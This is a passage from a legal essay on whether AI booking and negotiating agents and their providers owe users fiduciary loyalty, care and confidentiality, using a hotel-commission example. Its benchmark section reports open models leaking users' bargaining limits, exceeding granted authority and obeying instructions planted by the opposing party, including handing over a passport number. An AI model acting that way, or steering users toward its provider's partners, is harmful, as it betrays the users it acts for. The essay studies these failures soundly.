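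It is harder to say whether providers have undertaken anything. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the terms expressly accepted duties of loyalty or expressly denied that the provider was the user's legal agent. They put most of the risk on users through accuracy warnings, warranty disclaimers and caps on liability. OpenAI's business agreement calls the parties independent contractors, but its consumer terms contained no such language.

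Greenwood concludes that nobody should infer loyalty from ordinary consumer terms. That is sensible if the law requires an undertaking of loyalty, as *Elder Advocates* does. On Miller's account the terms matter less, because the provider must have taken on the power but need not have accepted the duties. A company that invites people to save a card and let its agent shop for them has taken on that power freely, and it could hardly deny knowing that the agent was spending their money.

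The survey covered general-purpose assistants, but a company that builds a specialised agent on top of one can write its own terms. Software suppliers to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because the firm's clients might otherwise lose the legal privilege that protects their communications. Greenwood takes this as evidence that the usual consumer terms are a market choice. The practice suggests that suppliers will accept such a role when customers need it, although consumers have much less bargaining power than law firms.

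### Several companies behind one agent

*Agents Aren't Agents* raises a problem for any answer that names a single provider. Before the user types anything, one company may have trained the model, another may host it under standing instructions, and a third may have built it into a product. The developer's instructions override the user's for safety and security. The paper concludes that the agent's loyalty is divided from the outset, but that an agent loyal only to its user would be worse because it might carry out illegal or harmful orders.

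Miller's distinction between authority and influence resolves much of this. Law schools, employers and regulators all influence how a human trustee makes decisions, but only the trustee has authority over the trust's money. In the trip example, the user gave the card to the company that offers the agent, so that company is the best candidate for fiduciary, even if it rents the model from someone else. The point about illegal orders is also less troubling than it looks, because loyalty does not require a human fiduciary to break the law either.

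Treating the deployer as the fiduciary works less well if the company that trained the model has built in a preference for its partners' hotels. The deployer may not know about the preference, and the user has given the developer no authority, so Miller's definition would not cover the company most at fault. Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on both developers and deployers, which covers this case better, though they limit it to agents under the company's control.

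The paper also describes a user who asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. It treats the user as, at best, a third party dealing with the airline, even though the agent serves the user's interests. That seems right, because few people expect a seller to be loyal to them. But if the airline's software picks the flight and charges the card, the airline has some discretion over the user's money. Miller could say that the airline is only selling its own seats. It isn't clear that this rules out a fiduciary relationship, since the user has also let the airline decide which seat to buy.

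### Courts or legislation

Two American proposals from 2026 put responsibility on companies, but they disagree about whether courts can impose it under existing law. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts can. He starts from an earlier proposal by the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to their users. In Marks's view, that proposal never took hold in law because platforms lack a defined purpose, meaningful delegation from users, and the kind of vulnerability that comes from trust. He thinks AI systems that companies market as advisers, therapists, agents and companions have these features.

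Marks argues that courts should look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. On this view, a chatbot's own words can help create a fiduciary duty, which falls on the deployer. The duty covers what the system in effect undertook to do, and the deployer should not be able to disclaim it through standard terms of service. Marks says courts already use this fact-specific inquiry for new relationships, so they can begin without new legislation.

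Genasci Smith and colleagues think the common law is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, because agency law requires the principal to exercise direct control over the legal agent's actions, and users don't control AI companies in that way. This is a good reason to doubt that the company is the user's legal agent, but it doesn't rule out every fiduciary relationship. The beneficiaries of a trust, for example, do not usually control the trustee. On Miller's theory, close control by the user would count against fiduciary status, since it would leave the other party with little discretion.

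Their case for legislation is stronger on enforcement. A user who never sees the cheaper hotel won't know that the agent steered them away from it, and the loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. They want Congress to follow the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a pensions law that makes a firm a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. They would begin with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, so the trip would probably fall outside the law at first. Yet the brief's example of disloyalty is an agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel.

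Miller's theory supports Marks on the role of courts, because a judge can apply the definition to a new kind of relationship without waiting for a legislature. The provider need not have expressly accepted the duties. Its marketing can be relevant evidence, because Cromwell said in *Galambos* that an undertaking may be implied where one party induced the other to rely on its loyalty.

But Miller is closer to Genasci Smith and colleagues on what triggers the duty. Their proposal applies only when an agent under a company's control "acts with delegated authority on a user's behalf", and only within that delegation. This is very similar to Miller's definition, although he would see no reason to confine the duty to particular industries. He could also accept their proposed legislation as an exceptional case in which the law declares an existing power to be fiduciary.

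The disagreement with Marks matters most for chatbots that only persuade. Suppose a companion chatbot talks a lonely user into a $1,500 trip with its provider's travel partner, and the user makes the booking. Marks might well find a fiduciary relationship because the chatbot cultivated the user's trust. Miller's definition excludes one because the user kept the authority to decide, however strong the chatbot's influence. This is a real drawback, since the user may be worse off than someone whose agent picked a slightly overpriced hotel. But Cromwell pointed out in *Galambos* that the law protects vulnerable people through many doctrines, not only fiduciary law.

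Genasci Smith and colleagues' pessimism about the courts seems more plausible in Canada, where a claimant would have to show that the provider had forsaken everyone else's interests. American courts are harder to predict. The researchers' case for legislation doesn't depend entirely on what courts would do, because users would struggle to detect disloyalty even if judges were willing to punish it.

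### Miller's place in writing about AI

No work was found that builds directly on Miller's theory to discuss AI or information fiduciaries, though this is weak evidence that none exists. The selected publications in Miller's curriculum vitae (Miller 2026) include none with AI in the title, but they do include a 2026 chapter, *The Fragmentation of Legal Personhood*, on legal personhood, the subject that matters most to Li's proposal.

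Writers on AI can also start from definitions other than Miller's. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman 2023) describes fiduciary duties as the duties of an agent hired to perform a task for a principal, often from a position of expertise or power. That description fits a hired adviser better than Miller's does, but it fits a parent less well because parents are not hired.

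## What the holder of the power owes, and what that would require of AI providers

Suppose the booking agent chooses a hotel at $310 a night when an equally good one costs $240. The more expensive hotel pays the provider an 8% commission that the user doesn't know about. Over three nights, the user spends $210 more than necessary and the provider earns $74.40. If the provider is the user's fiduciary, this looks like a clear case of disloyalty. Miller's reasons for calling it disloyal also affect what else the provider owes and how much the user can recover.

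### Why a fiduciary owes loyalty

Miller's 2011 article derives the duty of loyalty from structural vulnerability. A provider that can decide how to spend the user's money can also abuse that power, so Miller would require it to use the power only for the user. Taking on this power makes the provider responsible for the user only within its scope, so the provider does not have to rescue the user from old debts or bad habits.

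The beneficiary's exposure explains why a protective rule would be useful, but it explains less clearly why a fiduciary should hand over a profit that cost the beneficiary nothing. Miller gives a better answer in the 2013 article, where he argues that loyalty secures the beneficiary's exclusive claim to the power. A provider that picks a hotel to earn a commission has treated the power to spend its customer's money as its own. The wrong does not depend on who gains, so the provider would commit the same wrong if it steered the booking to help a charity.

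Matthew Conaglen, another legal scholar, thinks the duty of loyalty is meant to keep fiduciaries out of situations that might tempt them to breach their other duties. Miller objects that the remedies for disloyalty are stronger than the remedies for those other breaches, which would be odd if loyalty only guarded against them. This objection does not seem conclusive, since a preventive rule may need a strong remedy because so many breaches go unnoticed. But Miller explains better than Conaglen why the user has a claim to the commission.

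### Care, confidentiality and scope

Miller counts a duty as fiduciary if its content follows from the vulnerability present in every fiduciary relationship. The duty of loyalty meets this test, and he thinks a duty of care probably does too. American lawyers commonly speak of a fiduciary duty of care, but the Supreme Court of Canada has come to deny that it exists. Sceptics say the duty is just ordinary negligence law.

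Miller replies that the fiduciary duty arises automatically with the relationship and governs only the use of the power. The duty usually demands skill and diligence as well as reasonable care. It also covers purely financial losses and missed gains, which negligence law is reluctant to compensate. For example, trustees may be liable if they carelessly fail to exercise valuable stock options.

Miller makes this argument briefly and tentatively, and he concedes that a beneficiary's exposure to carelessness differs from anyone else's only in degree. That concession weakens his case, since his own test requires something distinctive about the relationship. The question still matters for AI agents because their carelessness can cause purely financial losses, such as overpaying for a hotel.

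On Miller's theory, confidentiality is not a fiduciary duty. A person can hold fiduciary power without learning any secrets, and the duty of confidence restricts how people use information, not how they use power. People who are not fiduciaries can also owe this duty, as the mining company did in *Lac Minerals*. Miller therefore leaves leaks to the general law on breach of confidence.

This is harder to apply when an agent negotiates. An agent that tells a hotel how much its user is willing to pay has revealed a secret, but it has also bargained badly, so Miller could treat the leak as a careless use of power. But a provider that sells the contents of the user's inbox to an advertiser isn't using the power to book hotels.

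Miller would have a court determine the scope of the duties by identifying the particular powers granted and the interests exposed to them. The court would look at the written terms, the circumstances, and what each side told the other. For the trip, the provider owes loyalty when it picks the hotel, but not when it sets the price of its own subscription. The duties normally end with the task, although a provider that can still cancel or rebook the room has kept some of the power.

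### What the user could recover

A court can order a fiduciary to compensate the beneficiary's loss as well as disgorge its own gain. *Four Questions on Fiduciaries* (Worthington, 2016) and Berryman's *Equitable Compensation* treat the two remedies separately. For the $310 hotel, compensation would cover the user's $210 loss, while disgorgement would take the provider's $74.40 gain. The hotel has the other $135.60, so disgorgement alone would not cover the user's loss.

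Disgorgement matters more when the user has no loss to be compensated for. Suppose both hotels cost $240 and the agent picks the one that pays 8%, which earns the provider $57.60. Miller (2013) argues in *Justifying Fiduciary Remedies* that disgorgement restores gains the beneficiary was already entitled to, because the beneficiary has an exclusive claim to the power. On that view, the user can claim the $57.60.

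Miller notes in his 2021 article that some fiduciaries must avoid every unauthorised conflict, while courts judge others by how their conduct materially affects the beneficiary's interests. The provider would breach the stricter standard by taking the $57.60 but might meet the more lenient one. Miller's 2013 justification seems to support the stricter standard.

The case is different if the agent books the same expensive room because it misread a price, and nobody pays the provider a commission. Then there is no disloyalty and no gain to disgorge. The user could recover the $210 for breach of a fiduciary duty of care only by showing fault, because Miller does not hold fiduciaries liable merely for a disappointing result. A provider that knew its agent often misread prices would be much more vulnerable to that claim than one that had tested it properly.

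A mistake that happens to earn the provider its 8% commission is a harder case. Under the stricter standard, the user would not have to prove that the commission influenced the choice, because the provider had an unauthorised interest and profited from it. This would help users considerably, since they usually can't find out why a model chose one hotel over another.

### The Stanford proposal and the AI AGENT Act

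Genasci Smith and colleagues propose at least four obligations for the companies behind consumer agents:

- **Disclosure.** They should tell users about referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
- **No harmful steering.** Their agents must not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
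- **Limits on data use.** They should use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else, such as advertising or model training.
- **Consent for high-stakes acts.** They should get the user's active agreement before certain serious actions, or actions in sensitive fields such as financial services.

The rules on disclosure and steering would both cover the $310 hotel. They are less strict than Miller's theory when the provider earns a commission on the $240 room. The user has suffered no material harm in that case, so the proposal would apparently let the provider keep its $57.60 after disclosing the arrangement. Under Miller's theory, the user would have to agree to the arrangement.

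The data rule goes furthest beyond Miller's theory. Genasci Smith and colleagues derive it from loyalty, citing a lawyer who trades shares on information learned from a client. Under agency law the lawyer is disloyal even if the client suffers no harm. The example is awkward for Miller, who would have to say that the lawyer has misused a confidence rather than a power. The difference matters in practice because the law on breach of confidence covers only confidential information, whereas the proposal covers everything a company learns through the agent, including what its users' purchases reveal about competing shops.

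Requiring consent for high-stakes acts also goes beyond Miller's theory. Under it, the beneficiary decides how much authority to grant, and a fiduciary who acts loyally and carefully within that authority does not have to ask again. The proposal would restrict the authority itself. That seems sensible for actions that are hard to reverse, though more because of the danger of error than because of any conflict of interest.

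Congress has a bill with similar aims. The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, would let users of large online platforms delegate shopping and account settings to an AI agent, with the agent's provider as their "authorized representative". Warner announced the bill's introduction on 21 July 2026 in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), though Genasci Smith and colleagues still called it a discussion draft in August. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) identified it as S. 5051 and reported that it was pending before the Senate commerce committee.

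According to the firm, providers would have to avoid self-dealing, follow the user's instructions, keep auditable records, and act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. They could not use the user's data for advertising or behavioural profiling. The Federal Trade Commission would register providers and could deregister those that broke the rules. The duty of care is close to the one Miller defends, and the data rules resemble those in the Stanford proposal.

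Genasci Smith and colleagues quote the draft as prohibiting conduct that benefits the agent "to the detriment of the user". That wording fits the $310 hotel better than the harmless commission. The bill also leaves much of the law on honest mistakes unsettled. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected. The bill does not allocate the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

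### Designing and testing for loyalty

Benthall and Shekman's 2023 paper, written before companies sold agents like Operator to consumers, set out a procedure for designing and auditing fiduciary AI. Designers study the context in which the system will work, identify the people it serves, assess those people's best interests, and then make the system loyal to those interests and appropriately careful. The steps are in a reasonable order, but a company could follow them and still not know whether its agent would pass up a commission.

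More recently, researchers have tested how agents behave. *Faithful Delegates* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. An AI agent bargains for a simulated user, who sets a limit on acceptable terms and a range of terms that the agent must check with the user before accepting. In 30% of the situations, the user tightens the limit partway through. The other side follows a script with fixed rules for making concessions, so every model faces the same opponent. If the agent reveals the user's limit, the other side offers exactly that amount and makes no further concessions.

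Liu took five duties from agency law:

- loyalty, which here means never accepting terms worse than the user's limit;
- obedience, which means staying within the authority granted or asking first;
- confidentiality about the user's limit, bargaining weaknesses and sensitive facts;
- candour, which Liu scored by whether the agent misreported offers to the user;
- diligence, which Liu scored by whether the agent escalated when a company stonewalled.

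An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. Liu reports candour and diligence separately.

Seventeen models whose weights anyone can download attempted 1,435 test scenarios, and their rates of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple rule-based program achieved 92%, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenario generator worked. Across all the models, 48% of agreements involved a breach of at least one of the three main duties. All but one of the models disclosed the user's limit more often than they broke it. In one case, a broadband company had offered a $140 credit. The agent threatened a formal complaint unless its client got at least $145, and the company gave her exactly $145.

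The models also followed instructions planted in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them. One model handed over a passport number after a fake compliance check. On Miller's theory, these failures would raise a question about the provider's care, not its loyalty, because the provider gains nothing from them.

These scores are weak evidence about the best commercial agents, because Liu tested no frontier commercial models and ran the open models with reasoning switched off or set low. Liu tried fixes on only one model, but the results are still instructive. Adding a checklist of fiduciary duties to the prompt made no significant difference to faithful success. A software check on binding actions stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it couldn't stop leaks because it did not inspect messages. A provider that only told its agent to be loyal might therefore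 struggle to show that it had taken due care.

The benchmark does not really test loyalty in Miller's sense. An agent that accepts terms below the user's limit has exceeded its authority, perhaps through incompetence, but nobody has paid its provider to make it do so. A better test for the hotel case would be to have an agent book the same trip many times while changing which hotel pays the commission. If its choices followed the commission, that would be good evidence of disloyalty. A provider could run this test fairly easily, but outsiders may not know which hotels pay commissions.

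### Provider rules and conflicting users

*Agents Aren't Agents* objects that an agent cannot be wholly loyal to its user if it must also obey its provider's rules. For Miller, loyalty requires only the faithful use of a particular power over particular interests. He notes that a company director may spend most of the week working for other companies. A provider's rule against buying weapons only limits the power the user receives. A hidden rule to prefer partner hotels is disloyal because it distorts the use of a power the user did grant.

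A provider could try to get around this by restricting its agent to partner hotels. If the user knows about the restriction, there seems to be little wrong with it, since nobody expects a shop assistant to recommend another shop. But if the provider advertises an agent that searches the whole market, it can't rely on a restriction buried in the terms, because Miller would count the advertising as evidence of what power the user granted.

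Conflicts between users are a more serious problem. Suppose one provider's agents act for both the buyer and the seller of a bicycle. The provider owes loyalty to both, but a better price for one is worse for the other. Miller gives the example of a lawyer, who may not represent another client in the same or a conflicting matter. Applied strictly, this rule would stop a large provider from negotiating for both sides of a deal between its customers without their consent. Keeping the two agents' information separate might help, but both would still be working for the same company.

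### Disclaimers

A provider might write in its terms of service that it owes users no loyalty. Miller observes that courts usually interpret narrowly or refuse to enforce clauses that exclude fiduciary liability completely, though they do let beneficiaries consent to particular departures from fiduciary duty. His theory can explain both practices. A provider that disclaims all loyalty keeps the power while denying that it belongs to the user. But because the power does belong to the user, the user can give some of it away, for instance by letting the provider keep its 8%.

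Marks opposes disclaimers in standard terms and would probably join Miller in rejecting a blanket one. A sentence in the terms saying that the provider "may receive commissions" is harder to judge, because Miller accepts partial exclusions but many users will have clicked through the terms without reading them. Miller says courts scrutinise this kind of consent strictly. A notice at booking that showed both the commission and the $240 alternative would be much better evidence that the user had agreed.

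Easterbrook and Fischel, who regard fiduciary duties as terms the parties would have chosen, would presumably be more willing to enforce a clear disclaimer. Their view has some merit, because some people would happily use a free agent funded by commissions. Miller's theory allows this if they give informed consent. Warner's bill might not, because its duties can't be waived. Davis Wright Tremaine expects those duties to push providers toward subscriptions and flat fees. The bill would protect people who never read the terms, but it might also take away a cheaper service that others would knowingly choose.
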